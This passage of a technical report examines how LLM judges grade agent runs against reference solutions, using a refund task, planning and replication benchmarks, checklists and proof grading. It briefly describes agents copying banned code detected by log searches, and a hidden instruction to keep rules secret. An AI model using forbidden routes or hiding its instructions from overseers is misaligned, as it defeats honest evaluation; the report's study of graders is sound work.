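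$$DC = 1 - \frac{\text{dependency violations}}{\text{dependencies that apply to the run}}$$

The reordered candidate respects all three pairs and scores 1. The pay-first candidate breaks two and scores 1/3. A run that checked the policy, paid, and only then verified the customer would break one pair and score 2/3, which is too high for a run that paid an unverified customer. For tasks like this, a single violation should fail the run. The measure also needs a separate check for missing calls. If a dependency applies only when both of its steps occur, an agent that never verifies the customer cannot break the rule about verifying first.

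### Where the dependencies come from

Many dependencies can be found in the data because one call often uses a value that another returned. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of how similarly different agents use tools, finds them with a program that searches for argument values also present in the results of earlier calls. The program ignores values shorter than three characters and uninformative ones such as "true" or status words. An LLM then checks that each remaining match makes sense. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, likewise draws an arrow between two calls only where one's arguments depend on the other's output.

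This works for the order lookup, which supplies the product for the policy check and the amount for the refund. It fails for the identity check, which returns something like "verified: true", because the refund tool doesn't take that value as an argument. A graph built only from data would require only that the lookup come before the policy check and the refund. Eight of the 24 orders satisfy this requirement, including the pay-first one. Paying first is a mistake because of dependencies set by business rules, and no value passed between calls reveals them.

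*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of dependency. It has 580 tasks for customer-service, email, calendar and similar agents, and an LLM writes the reference for each. The LLM's instructions allow a dependency when a call reads another's result, when a call can run only if another has succeeded, or when business logic requires the order. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents stage by stage, has its model add an arrow only for a "true non-commutable" dependency, one where swapping the two steps would matter.

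Such dependencies seem to be a minority of the orderings that look natural. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to carry out several actions at once, built a dependency graph over a library of 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on pairs of tools, and a fourth broke ties. They found 43,087 hard dependencies, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces, and 104,416 soft ones, where an order is usual but not mandatory. About 71% of the ordering relations were soft, so a grader should not enforce them by default. For 5,258 pairs, the models found a dependency in each direction. These figures are only a rough guide to real tasks because they rest on models' votes and count pairs of tools rather than how often agents use them.

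### What a judge has to infer

To accept exactly the three valid orders, an LLM judge that receives only the four numbered steps has to infer the dependencies.

The tool descriptions help the judge infer one of these ordering rules. If the policy tool requires a product number, and only the order record supplies it, the lookup has to come first. Inferring that the refund must come last takes some understanding of what the checks are for. The hardest thing to establish is that *no* rule connects the identity check to the lookup. Another shop might forbid its staff to open an order before confirming who is asking. The only valid order would then be identity, lookup, policy, refund, and the reference would be wrong. The four steps look the same for both shops, so the judge can't tell which shop's rules apply unless the prompt includes them.

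Putting the dependencies in the prompt is safer. The judge in Naik and colleagues' benchmark receives each expected call with the numbers of the calls it depends on. A call with no dependencies can run at any time, and every other call must wait until its dependencies have finished. In one task, the user asks for all orders from the past 30 days. The agent has to fetch the customer's profile and today's date before it lists the orders, but it can fetch those two in either order or at the same time.

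If an agent issues the identity check and the refund in the same turn, a flat list of calls may show the check first and match the reference, even though the agent committed to the refund before it could see whether the check had passed. Naik and colleagues therefore group the calls by turn, and under their rule this run fails. A full grader would also have to confirm that the check succeeded, because an agent can make the calls in a valid order but issue the refund even after the check returns "no match".

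Developers who don't want to write a graph can state the rules in words. A sample rubric from ADK requires the agent to call the geocoding tool before the weather tool. The judge answers yes or no to each rule several times, takes the majority answer, and averages the results across the rules. Three such rules would cover the refund: the lookup comes before the policy check, the policy check comes before any refund, and the identity check comes before any refund. As with subgoals, a run should pass only if it satisfies every rule, so the passing score should be 1.0.

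### Comparing tool arguments

Two runs can make the same calls in the same order but pass different arguments. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if they use the same tool with exactly the same arguments. Its other settings ignore the arguments, or accept a call whose arguments are a subset or a superset of the reference's. A developer can also set a rule for one tool by listing the fields that must match or by supplying a function that compares two calls. The README's example function ignores capitalization, so "san francisco" matches "San Francisco".

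The invented differences below show why one setting rarely suits a whole call.

| Argument of the refund call | Reference | Candidate | Is the difference harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 60 | 60.00 | Yes |
| Reason | arrived broken | damaged in delivery | Yes |
| Purchase date | 2026-03-04 | 03/04/2026 | Only if the tool reads it as 4 March |
| Send a confirmation email | (absent) | yes | Probably |
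| Account to credit | 40718263 | 40718623 | No |

An exact text comparison rejects all five, while one that ignores arguments accepts them all, including a payment to someone else's account. Comparing only selected fields is better, but it depends on selecting the right ones. An example in the documentation of Pydantic, a Python toolkit, checks that a refund call has order number 12345. By default, the check ignores extra arguments. If the refund tool also takes an amount, a 600-dollar refund for the 60-dollar kettle would pass.

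Naik and colleagues set a rule for each argument instead. An "exact" argument, such as an identifier, must match the reference except for capitalization. A "semantic" argument, such as text the agent composes, can have any equivalent wording. An "implicit" argument is one the agent infers, and it can be missing or freely added. The reference can also list several acceptable values. Dates belong to the exact group, and the paper gives an example of a real failure in which an agent writes a date with slashes for a tool that expects hyphens. Software may not treat two date formats as equivalent even when a reader would, so the judge needs the tool's description, or at least its response, to decide whether a different format is acceptable.

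Search queries are the clearest case for semantic comparison. "Cheap flights to Rome" and "low-cost Rome airfare" express the same request, and no list of acceptable values could cover every phrasing. But a search engine may return different pages for the two, so it is more useful to check whether the results contained what the agent needed. In a simpler example from LangChain's README, the reference looks up the weather for "San Francisco" and the candidate for "SF", and the judge rightly accepts the run because the difference affects neither its correctness nor its essential steps.

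The same tolerance is dangerous for the account number. The two numbers in the table differ only in that two adjacent digits are swapped, and a judge that tolerates small differences in form could overlook the swap. It makes sense to compare identifiers with a program instead of the judge, since a program does this perfectly and takes almost no compute. But many systems generate a new ticket or session number in every run, so a correct candidate's number will never match the one in the reference. *DynSTEER* forbids its model to copy such values into a reference unless they appear in a source the model is allowed to use. For these arguments, the grader should compare the value with what an earlier tool returned in the candidate's own run.

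### BabelJudge: testing whether judges notice damage

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) introduces a tool for testing whether judges catch a swapped digit. The tool takes a good reference trajectory, damages a copy in one known way, and asks the judge which version is better without labeling the original. Because the damaged version was made from the good one, the right answer is known without human graders. The judge sees each pair in both orders to control for position bias, which a later section covers.

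There are nine kinds of damage. The examples apply them to the refund.

| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrupt one argument, by reversing a text or changing a number | The agent refunds 65 dollars |
| Swap a tool's name for another from the same run | A second policy check replaces the identity check |
| Insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist | The agent calls an invented "approve customer" tool |
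| Remove a required argument | The refund call has no order number |
| Add a nonsense argument | The refund call includes "color: seven" |
| Drop a step before the last | The identity check disappears |
| Corrupt a tool's result | The order lookup returns a garbled price |
| Stop the run halfway | The agent stops after the policy check |
| Append repeated steps | The agent checks the policy again at the end |

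The main metric, tool accuracy, is how often the judge prefers the reference. Argument accuracy is the same figure for corrupted and missing arguments only. Hallucination detection covers the invented tools, and trajectory-length bias is how often the judge prefers the version padded with repeated steps. A combined score also penalizes position bias. The judge can read a compact list of calls with their results or the full run with the agent's thoughts.

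KC calls a judge's failure to notice that an agent passed wrong values to a tool "argument blindness". The paper warns that a judge that does well on ordinary text may still prefer a smoother-sounding run with wrong arguments. This is plausible, but KC's agent tasks are handmade demonstrations and it reports no results for agents, so it doesn't show how common argument blindness is among judges that score them. Its published measurements cover only text and use one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten reference answers in each of four languages. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the undamaged answer to the damaged one in 81.5% of English comparisons and 66% of Swahili ones. Changed numbers were one of the five kinds of damage tested, but KC doesn't report how often the judge noticed them.

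Because the reference is always the right choice in this design, future results could show whether a judge detects damage but not whether it tolerates harmless changes. None of the nine alterations reorders steps. Some of them may be harmless, since many tools ignore an unknown argument and changing a search limit from 10 results to 12 rarely matters. If a developer used the same pairs to test judges that are told which trajectory is the reference, a judge that rejected every deviation would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject the reordered refund.

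A balanced test would include a harmless and a damaged variation of each reference solution. For the refund, the harmless version would swap the two checks, and the damaged version would move the payment ahead of them. If a judge rejected 95% of the damaged versions and 40% of the harmless ones, a test with only damaged versions would miss the false rejections.

### Experiments that measure tolerance

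Mohammadi made one measurement of this kind on a simulated refund desk, though for a mechanical rule that required the same tool calls as a scripted solution, in the same order. The rule raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs of the script, as expected, because it was copied from the script. Mohammadi then had a 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests. A checker with eight rules about the procedure passed 47 of these runs, and the fixed-order rule flagged 27 of the 47. Most of the flagged runs had passed the case to a human more than once, and 17 had done so without first checking whether the customer was eligible for a refund.

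Allowing extra calls reduced the number of flagged runs from 27 to those 17. Whether those 17 contain a mistake is debatable. The written procedure requires an eligibility check before any money moves, and no money moved. But it also requires the agent to pass on a case when the customer is *not* eligible, which the agent can hardly know without checking. The repeated calls in the other ten runs are easier to excuse.

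Mohammadi also gave the 60 runs to an LLM judge, the same model that had driven the agent. The judge had the written procedure but no reference solution. It flagged only 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, so it was far more tolerant than the fixed-order rule. All four contained a repeated call, and they may not all be false alarms, because the checker can't detect every kind of mistake. The judge was also poor at finding faults, flagging only 6 of the 13 runs that the checker had failed.

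Naik and colleagues compared their reference-based judge with human annotators and found agreement on 56 of 60 cases. This is little evidence that the judge tolerates valid variation, because the tasks were selected to have one right path. During validation, the researchers had removed tasks with several valid orders or argument values because they were graded inconsistently. Among the failures the judge found, wrong order accounted for only 0.6% to 4.4%, depending on the agent. If real ordering mistakes are that rare elsewhere, most of the reordered runs that a strict comparison rejects will be correct.

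The evidence on changed arguments is better. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on argument values known to be correct. In one case, an agent booking a rental car passed a vehicle number that it had correctly taken from an earlier search. The judges' prompt contained only the first 1,000 of the search result's 8,560 characters, and the number came later. All four judges shown in the example rejected the number.

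To compare judges fairly, Ma and colleagues set each judge's passing score so that it accepted 80% of all correct values on a benchmark. The judges' acceptance rates were then 56 to 81 percentage points lower for correct values whose source had been cut from the prompt, like the vehicle number, than for correct values that appeared in the visible conversation.

Missing evidence explains much of that drop, but acceptance also fell where no evidence had been cut. If a user doesn't mention an argument, the agent can correctly use the default in the tool's description. The judges could read that description, and defaults were correct about as often as values from the conversation (77% and 75%). Acceptance was still 14 to 51 points lower for correct defaults than for correct values from the conversation. For most of these cases, the researchers tested two additions to the prompt with four of the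 judges. Repeating the default, with a list of related words from the request, changed acceptance by at most about six points. Adding a short explanation of why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%.

Another language model had written those explanations after reading the full history, without seeing the candidate's value. Adding them to the prompt improved the four judges on all three benchmarks, but the improvement depends on the explanation being right. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, replacing the correct value in the explanation with a wrong one lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of the wrong values by 20 to 58 points. The judges were largely checking whether the candidate matched the stated value, and did little to work out whether that value was right.

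A judge that works this way would probably also reject a correct value that differs from the stated one, such as an equally good search query. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk but could not measure it, because their data has only one correct value for each argument. Their largest judge had 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. Measuring how often judges reject the reordered refund would require giving them a reference and a set of runs that differ from it only in harmless ways. None of the experiments above did this.

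## Different routes to the same result

A reference solution records one way of doing a task, and most tasks have several. The steps of the refund can be done in three valid orders, and either of two tools can return the money, so there are six correct runs of four calls each. The number of correct runs grows quickly with the length of the task. If an agent makes ten independent choices, each with two acceptable options, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, correct runs.

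A judge that scores solutions by how closely they resemble the reference will rate the other five refunds below it, although all six are equally good. If the passing score is high enough, the judge will wrongly reject those five. On a graded scale, it will take points off, as CTFJudge does when a working method isn't in the expert's write-up.

Resemblance is also hard to score consistently. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that replicate social-science studies, grades each piece of information an agent extracts on a scale of 0 to 3, based on how closely its meaning matches an expert's version. Human raters agreed only moderately on a sample of 53 extractions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.591 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scores from two LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5, had a correlation of just 0.403.

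### The Agent Planning Benchmark

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes judge instructions meant to prevent this kind of false rejection, and a test of the judge on correct plans that differ from the reference. The benchmark has 4,209 planning tasks in 22 domains. In some, the agent writes a complete plan in advance, with a list of tool calls. In others, it sees a partly finished run and proposes the next one to three actions. The rest add irrelevant tools, a broken tool or a condition that makes the task impossible. Nobody executes the plans in the main benchmark, so the judge must decide from the text whether they would succeed.

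The references come from runs that solve the tasks. For four of the six data sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made existing tasks harder and simulated a successful run. Programs, language models and the researchers then checked the runs. For tasks that call for a complete plan, Claude condensed the runs into plans. Two researchers reviewed each of these 1,109 tasks. Sun and colleagues describe each reference as a validated, feasible solution, but don't claim it is the only one or the best.

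The judge decides whether the candidate's plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and reports any of six kinds of error, including violated constraints, misused tools and faulty logic. For complete plans, it is told to check for "solvability" and not "similarity", and to treat the expert's plan as one valid solution that the candidate doesn't have to match. Logic errors are likewise limited to defects such as a missing prerequisite or a result that isn't available yet, and a mere departure from the reference doesn't count. The reordered refund therefore has no logic error, while the pay-first refund has two missing prerequisites.

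If the candidate's tool calls are fundamentally different from the expert's, the instructions require the judge to critically analyze why. This is sensible, because resemblance to a working plan is some evidence that a plan will work. But it also means that a correct plan gets more scrutiny when it takes an unusual route.

### Judging with and without the reference

Sun and colleagues graded 720 plans and steps by hand and compared their verdicts with those of several judges. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report. Precision is the share of accepted work that is correct, and recall is the share of correct work that a judge accepts.

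| Judge | Agreement with humans | Correct work rejected (of 413) | Wrong work accepted (of 307) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.22% | 12 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.58% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 88.61% | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.83% | 42 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.61% | 40 | 114 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.14% | 91 | 88 |

With the reference, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected 3% of the correct work and wrongly accepted 14% of the wrong work. Without it, those rates rose to 10% and 31%. The reference reduced false rejections in this test, even though a judge that has one might be expected to reject plans that differ from it. Without a reference, the judge can reject a good plan because it compares it with an incorrect solution of its own.

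The labelers had also written the benchmark and could compare each candidate with the reference. If the reference influenced them as well as the judge, some of the agreement comes from that shared influence, and the comparison overstates how useful the reference is. The effect is about 11 percentage points, which is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

### Correct plans that differ from the reference

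While labeling, the researchers noted that 54 of the 267 correct cases, about one in five, took a different route from the reference. A judge that required the reference's route would have rejected all 54. The table shows how many cases each of three judges rejected in each group, calculated from the reported agreement rates.

| Judge | Different from the reference (54) | Follows the reference (213) |
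|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 (7.4%) | 4 (1.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (5.6%) | 9 (4.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 2 (3.7%) | 21 (9.9%) |

All three judges accepted more than 90% of the solutions that differed from the reference. This is the best evidence so far in this report that a judge can see a reference and still accept other routes. But Gemini 3 Pro, the judge that Sun and colleagues chose for the benchmark, rejected these solutions about four times as often as ones that resembled the reference. GPT-5 rejected far more correct work overall, but hardly any of it because of an unusual route.

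These differences come from a handful of cases. Four rejections out of 54 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 18%. The test also counts a plan as a valid alternative only if the researchers recognized it as correct. If both the researchers and the judge mistook a strange but valid plan for a wrong one, it counts as a wrong plan that the judge caught.

### Resemblance in the grading instructions

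Even in a benchmark designed to accept other routes, some of the wording still rewards resemblance to the expert's solution. The paper's description of its metrics for complete plans defines a grade of 0.8 as almost perfect work that "follows expert logic closely" with a minor error. A plan with an equally minor error but different logic has no obvious place on that scale. In the printed judge prompt, a plan with the same grade must satisfy the task's requirements, whether or not its path matches the expert's. If the judge ran with that prompt, only the description has this problem, but a developer who built a judge from the description would reintroduce it.

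The instructions for judging single steps have a more serious contradiction. They say that a different valid approach should not lose points and that the reference is only one possible solution. Yet their example of a step that scores 0.8 uses "slightly different but equally valid search terms" or a different valid range of pages. A step can get 0.8 only if it contains a minor error, and any error makes the step incorrect. Judges will therefore mark a valid search as incorrect if they follow the example, but give it full marks if they follow the general principle.

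The same instructions tell the judge to treat any doubt as an error. Unfamiliar steps are more likely to raise doubt, so this rule can penalize other routes even though it doesn't mention the reference. In a caption, the paper faults one proposed step for combining work too aggressively and "deviating from expected sequential approach". The step may also have had a real defect, but the instructions say not to punish deviation from the expected sequence.

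Developers can find such contradictions by reading each example in a rubric as a rule and checking what verdict the reordered refund would get under it. The benchmark's variant on efficient planning, which adds cheaper tools that combine several steps, has a clearer rule. The judge must mark a cheaper or shorter valid path as fully correct, even if it deviates from the expert's.

### Several references

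Even with better wording, the judge still has only one example of a correct solution. A developer can add more references and accept a candidate that matches any of them. For the refund, one reference per payment tool would be enough if the judge also had the rules about order. This approach suits tasks with a few distinct methods and only small variations within each.

Accepting more than one route to a solution can reverse the ranking of two models. In 300 cases in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, a tool fails and the agent has access to a designated substitute. GPT-4o switched to the substitute 42% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44%. The judge is also told to accept any other tool if using it is a reasonable step toward solving the task. With those cases included, GPT-4o succeeds 89% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%.

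Each additional reference takes an expert's time, and someone has to confirm that it works, because a wrong candidate could match a faulty reference. If the judge compares the candidate with each reference separately and keeps the best score, an extra reference can raise the score but never lower it, so it may add false acceptances as well as remove false rejections. Even a large set of references will not cover a method that none of the experts thought of. Sun and colleagues did not test how many false rejections a second or third full reference would prevent.

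### Requirement checklists

A checklist gives the conditions that any correct solution must meet, rather than the steps the reference takes. Someone still has to derive those conditions from a known solution, and they can easily copy its steps into the checklist by accident. The table shows two checklists made from the refund reference, one that copies its steps and one that states the conditions.

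| Step in the reference | Item that copies the step | Item that states the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Check the refund policy | The agent calls the policy tool second | The agent has read the policy before any money moves |
| Verify the customer's identity | The agent calls the identity tool third | The agent has confirmed the customer's identity before any money moves |
| Issue the refund | The agent calls the refund tool | Exactly $60 goes back to the card that paid |

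The reordered candidate fails the first two copied items, and the other-tool candidate fails the third. Both pass every item in the last column, where the pay-first candidate fails two.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists on a much larger scale. Agents receive a machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results, without looking at the authors' code. The benchmark covers 20 papers and has 8,316 individual requirements, each graded pass or fail. Each paper's requirements form a tree whose root is the successful replication of the paper. The branches are the paper's contributions, and the smallest items are specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

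The score of each item above the bottom level is the weighted average of the items directly below it:

$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, s(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here *v* is an item, the sum runs over the items *c* directly below it, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the importance the researchers assigned to *c*. The score at the root is the final score. An average suits replication, where partial progress is worth something, but not the refund, where every requirement has to be met.

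Each requirement in the tree concerns the code, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. A few are as specific as any reference solution. For example, one requires a component to divide its input values into 32 bins by a particular method. This is fair when the task is to replicate a paper that specifies the method. If the task were only to build a system that performs as well, a good design with 64 bins would fail the same requirement.

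Checklists on this scale took many tens of hours per paper to write. Two engineers drafted each one, and one of the original paper's authors reviewed it. Starace and colleagues tried having models such as OpenAI's o1 write the checklists but found the results unreliable. They also acknowledge that many other checklists for the same papers would be "no less valid". Two teams could therefore give the same replication different scores because they weighted its parts differently, even if both graded every item correctly.

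### How well judges check requirements

PaperBench's judge grades one requirement at a time. It receives the paper, the requirement, some of the preceding requirements and the relevant files. If the code is too long, it first ranks the files and reads up to ten. To test the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared its verdicts with theirs. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect grader. Random verdicts scored 0.49. The chosen judge, o3-mini, scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, and GPT-4o scored 0.73 and cost $120.

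Accuracy depended on what the judge had to check. With o3-mini as the judge, F1 was 0.94 for whether results matched, 0.82 for whether code had run and 0.72 for whether code was correct. Results are easier to judge because the evidence is a number in an output file. Judging whether unfamiliar code meets a requirement is hard in the same way as judging whether an unfamiliar plan would work.

Later work with newer models shows higher accuracy. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases, each with one requirement, an agent's work and a human verdict, and measured the balanced accuracy of 18 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding runs, with 89.4%. Human annotators scored about 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the final labels. The best judges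 were about as accurate as individual annotators, although the researchers had removed the 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Coding runs are harder partly because they are longer, averaging 49,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) against 7,000 for the reports. Some errors occur because the judge answers an easier question than the one on the checklist. In an example based on a real case, a hidden instruction tells an assistant never to reveal passwords or mention the rule itself. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The checklist requires that the assistant not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the judge marks this as satisfied because the assistant kept the key secret.

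Putting all the requirements in one prompt takes fewer calls than checking each separately, but Peng and colleagues found that it is less accurate. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well judges assess whether chatbots follow instructions, also found that judging items separately works better than judging the whole checklist at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes one mechanism, in which the verdict on a requirement can change with the other requirements in the prompt, even though the work being graded is the same.

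A long checklist also multiplies the opportunities for false rejection. Suppose a correct run must pass every item, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one. With *n* items, the chance of rejecting the run is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 23% for five items and 40% for ten. Averaging, as PaperBench does, makes a single mistake less costly but can hide a serious failure. A practical compromise is to require only the few items whose failure makes the work unacceptable, such as the identity check, and average the rest.

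A bad checklist can make a judge less accurate than having no checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which carelessly generated criteria lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another study it covers, replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written criteria tended to concern format and length and to omit unstated but essential conditions, such as whether the task was feasible. A checklist that a model writes from a reference solution is therefore likely to include incidental features of that solution and miss some of the reasons it works.

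The survey also reports a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that the resulting scores don't correlate with. This is a strong argument against using one checklist for every task, but a much weaker one against a checklist written for a single refund, where people largely agree on what counts as a good result.

### Accepting any route to the right end state

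A grader can also ignore the method and check only the result. This avoids rejecting solutions just because their method is unusual, provided the check accepts every correct result. In PaperBench, o3-mini did best on requirements about results, which suggests that judges are most accurate on this kind of question. Starace and colleagues note that they could have used only those requirements, because replicating a paper means matching its results.

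They decided against grading results alone because it gives no credit for partial progress. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 35.4% of the code requirements and o1 met 19.5%. On results, all six models scored between 0% and 0.7%, so a benchmark of results alone would hardly have distinguished them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and such a benchmark would lose less information about agents that finish more of the work.

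An end-state check also accepts forbidden routes. PaperBench agents may not use the original authors' code, but a copied program would produce the right results. A separate program therefore searches the agents' logs for banned web addresses and passes any matches to a person. The researchers disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way. An agent that pays a refund before the identity check also leaves correct final records, so the grader needs a similar check on the order of steps. It can accept any route to a $60 refund in which no payment comes before the identity check.

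### Sending disagreements to a person

Human review is expensive, so it has to be selective. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading one PaperBench submission by hand costs $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. That is 18 times the cost of their judge. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours labeling their 2,458 requirements, or roughly 12 minutes each, including a second opinion. The two sets of human labels disagreed on 9.6% of the requirements, so even human verdicts sometimes need review.

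One way to select cases for human review is to run two judges and pick only those on which they disagree. On the 720 planning cases, Gemini 3 Pro made 56 errors and GPT-5 made 82. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of these errors the two judges shared, but it can be at most 40, given the counts of each type of error. A person would therefore have to review between 58 and 138 cases, or 8% to 19% of the total. If that person was always right, only the 0 to 40 shared errors would remain.

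The range is wide because reviewing disagreements finds only errors that the judges don't share. If both judges reject the refund because it was made with a different tool from the one in the reference, they agree and nobody looks at the case. Two judges with the same reference are likely to share this kind of mistake. Running one judge without the reference should produce more useful disagreements, but reviewers will have more cases to read because that judge will make more errors of its own.

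A developer mainly concerned about false rejections could instead review everything the judge rejects. For Gemini 3 Pro, this would mean reading 275 cases to find 12 correct ones, or about 23 cases per correction. Reviewing accepted cases would turn up about one wrong solution in every ten. The developer could reduce the work by reviewing only rejections where the judge's explanation mentions a departure from the reference but no resulting harm.

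### Plausible plans that would fail

One objection to accepting unfamiliar plans is that the judge will also accept some that sound reasonable but don't work. False acceptance is already the more common error in the planning test, where Gemini 3 Pro accepted 44 wrong cases and rejected 12 correct ones. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer a stricter judge.

Small samples suggest that a judge can catch bad plans without insisting on the reference's route. GPT-5 accepted only 28 of the wrong cases, fewer than any other judge in the comparison, and it also rejected the fewest of the different but correct solutions, two of 54. Most of the correct solutions it rejected followed the reference. Removing the reference from Gemini's prompt increased both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so a reference can help a judge recognize failing plans even when solutions aren't required to follow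 it.

A harder problem is that a judge reading a plan can only predict what will happen. Sun and colleagues compared such predictions with real outcomes on 200 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Three models wrote plans, revised them once after a critique and carried out both versions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of plans judged correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, while the average reward for the completed tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The other two models gained about 30 percentage points in judged correctness and 0.03 to 0.07 in reward.

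If each task earns either 0 or 1, these figures imply that at least 19% of the tasks succeeded before the revision with a plan the judge had marked wrong, and at least 14.5% failed afterward with a plan it had marked correct. Not all of these mismatches are the judge's mistakes, because an agent can recover from a bad plan or carry out a good one badly. The critique used the same error categories as the final grading, so some revisions may have improved the plan's grade more than its chances of success.

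Sun and colleagues emphasize that reward rose for every model, which supports using the judge's criticisms to improve plans. The size of the gap is still a reason not to use the judge's verdict as a substitute for running the plan. Where a test environment exists, the grader can run an unfamiliar plan and check the end state, along with the few requirements that concern the path. For the refund made with a different tool, this would show whether the general payments tool returns the money to the customer's card, which can't be determined from the reference or the plan.

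## Mathematical proofs that argue differently from the reference

A grader can test an unfamiliar refund method by running it and checking the result, but it can't test a proof that way. The problem usually gives the conclusion in advance ("prove that…"), so good and bad proofs reach the same conclusion. When a candidate's argument differs from the reference proof, the judge has to decide whether the argument itself is valid.

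### Three proofs of one formula

Suppose the task is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². The reference proof uses induction, which shows that a formula holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number *k* it also holds for *k* + 1. For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², then adding the next odd number, 2*k* + 1, gives

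$$k^2 + (2k+1) = (k+1)^2.$$

The pairing proof starts with the sum written forward and then backward, with the two lines added term by term. The first pair is 1 and 2*n* − 1, the second is 3 and 2*n* − 3, and so on. Each of the *n* pairs adds up to 2*n*, so twice the sum is 2*n*², and the sum is *n*². This proof is complete and correct, and it doesn't use induction.

The copied proof follows the reference's outline. It checks *n* = 1 and assumes that the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*². It then states that "by the formula" the first *k* + 1 odd numbers add up to (*k* + 1)² = *k*² + 2*k* + 1, and concludes that the formula holds for every *n*. This is circular, because it uses the formula for *k* + 1 to prove that same case. The same argument would "prove" that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*³, since that formula also holds for *n* = 1, but the first two odd numbers add up to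 4, not 8.

A judge that grades proofs by their resemblance to the reference will score the copied proof higher than the pairing proof. The copied proof has the reference's starting case, assumption, algebra and conclusion in the same order, while the pairing proof shares little with the reference except the formula.

A marking scheme written for the reference can lead a judge to make the same mistake. Mathematics competitions commonly mark proofs from 0 to 7, and the table shows the result of applying an invented scheme literally.

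| Item in the scheme | Points available | Pairing proof | Copied proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks *n* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Assumes the formula for *k* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds 2*k* + 1 to reach (*k* + 1)² | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Concludes that the formula holds for every *n* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **1** | **3** |

The pairing proof deserves 7 and the copied proof deserves 0 or 1, but a judge that awards the four points just because *k*² + 2*k* + 1 appears would give the copied proof 7.

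### Partial credit for another method

To grade the pairing proof properly, the judge has to check that each step follows from the ones before it. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells a judge that has no reference solution to read from the beginning and stop at the first wrong or unjustified step. If the judge finds no such step in a complete proof, it can award full marks, whatever the method.

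An incomplete proof is harder to mark because the judge also has to decide how far it got. The judge prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the evaluation platform MathArena, instructs the judge to match the steps of a proof that uses a different valid method to the items in the marking scheme that play an equivalent role. The judge shouldn't deduct points for items that the method doesn't need. In the pairing proof, showing that every pair adds up to 2*n* is equivalent to the four-point item, and there is no need to check *n* = 1 separately.

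Mapping won't reveal a gap that only the other method can have. A common shortcut is to pair terms within a single copy of the sum and conclude that *n*/2 pairs, each adding to 2*n*, make *n*². When *n* is odd, the middle term has no partner. With five terms, for example, 1 pairs with 9 and 3 pairs with 7, but 5 is left over. The result is still right because the leftover term equals *n*, half of a pair's total, but the proof has to show this. The reference uses induction, which has no middle term, so neither it nor its scheme would lead the judge to look for one. If the judge does find the gap, it must decide how much to deduct with no scheme item to consult.

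*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related difficulty. A model that can solve a problem, but not by the method the candidate tried, can't easily tell how close the candidate came to a proof.

Grading schemes vary in how closely they are tied to one method. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write schemes from reference proofs. Experts found about 85% of them reasonable, but noted that partial credit typically followed the steps of the official solution. On one olympiad problem, the human-written scheme awarded points for how strong a bound the solver had proved. This kind of scheme works for any method, like the requirement checklists described earlier, and is better when a problem has meaningful intermediate results.

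### How closely judges match expert marks

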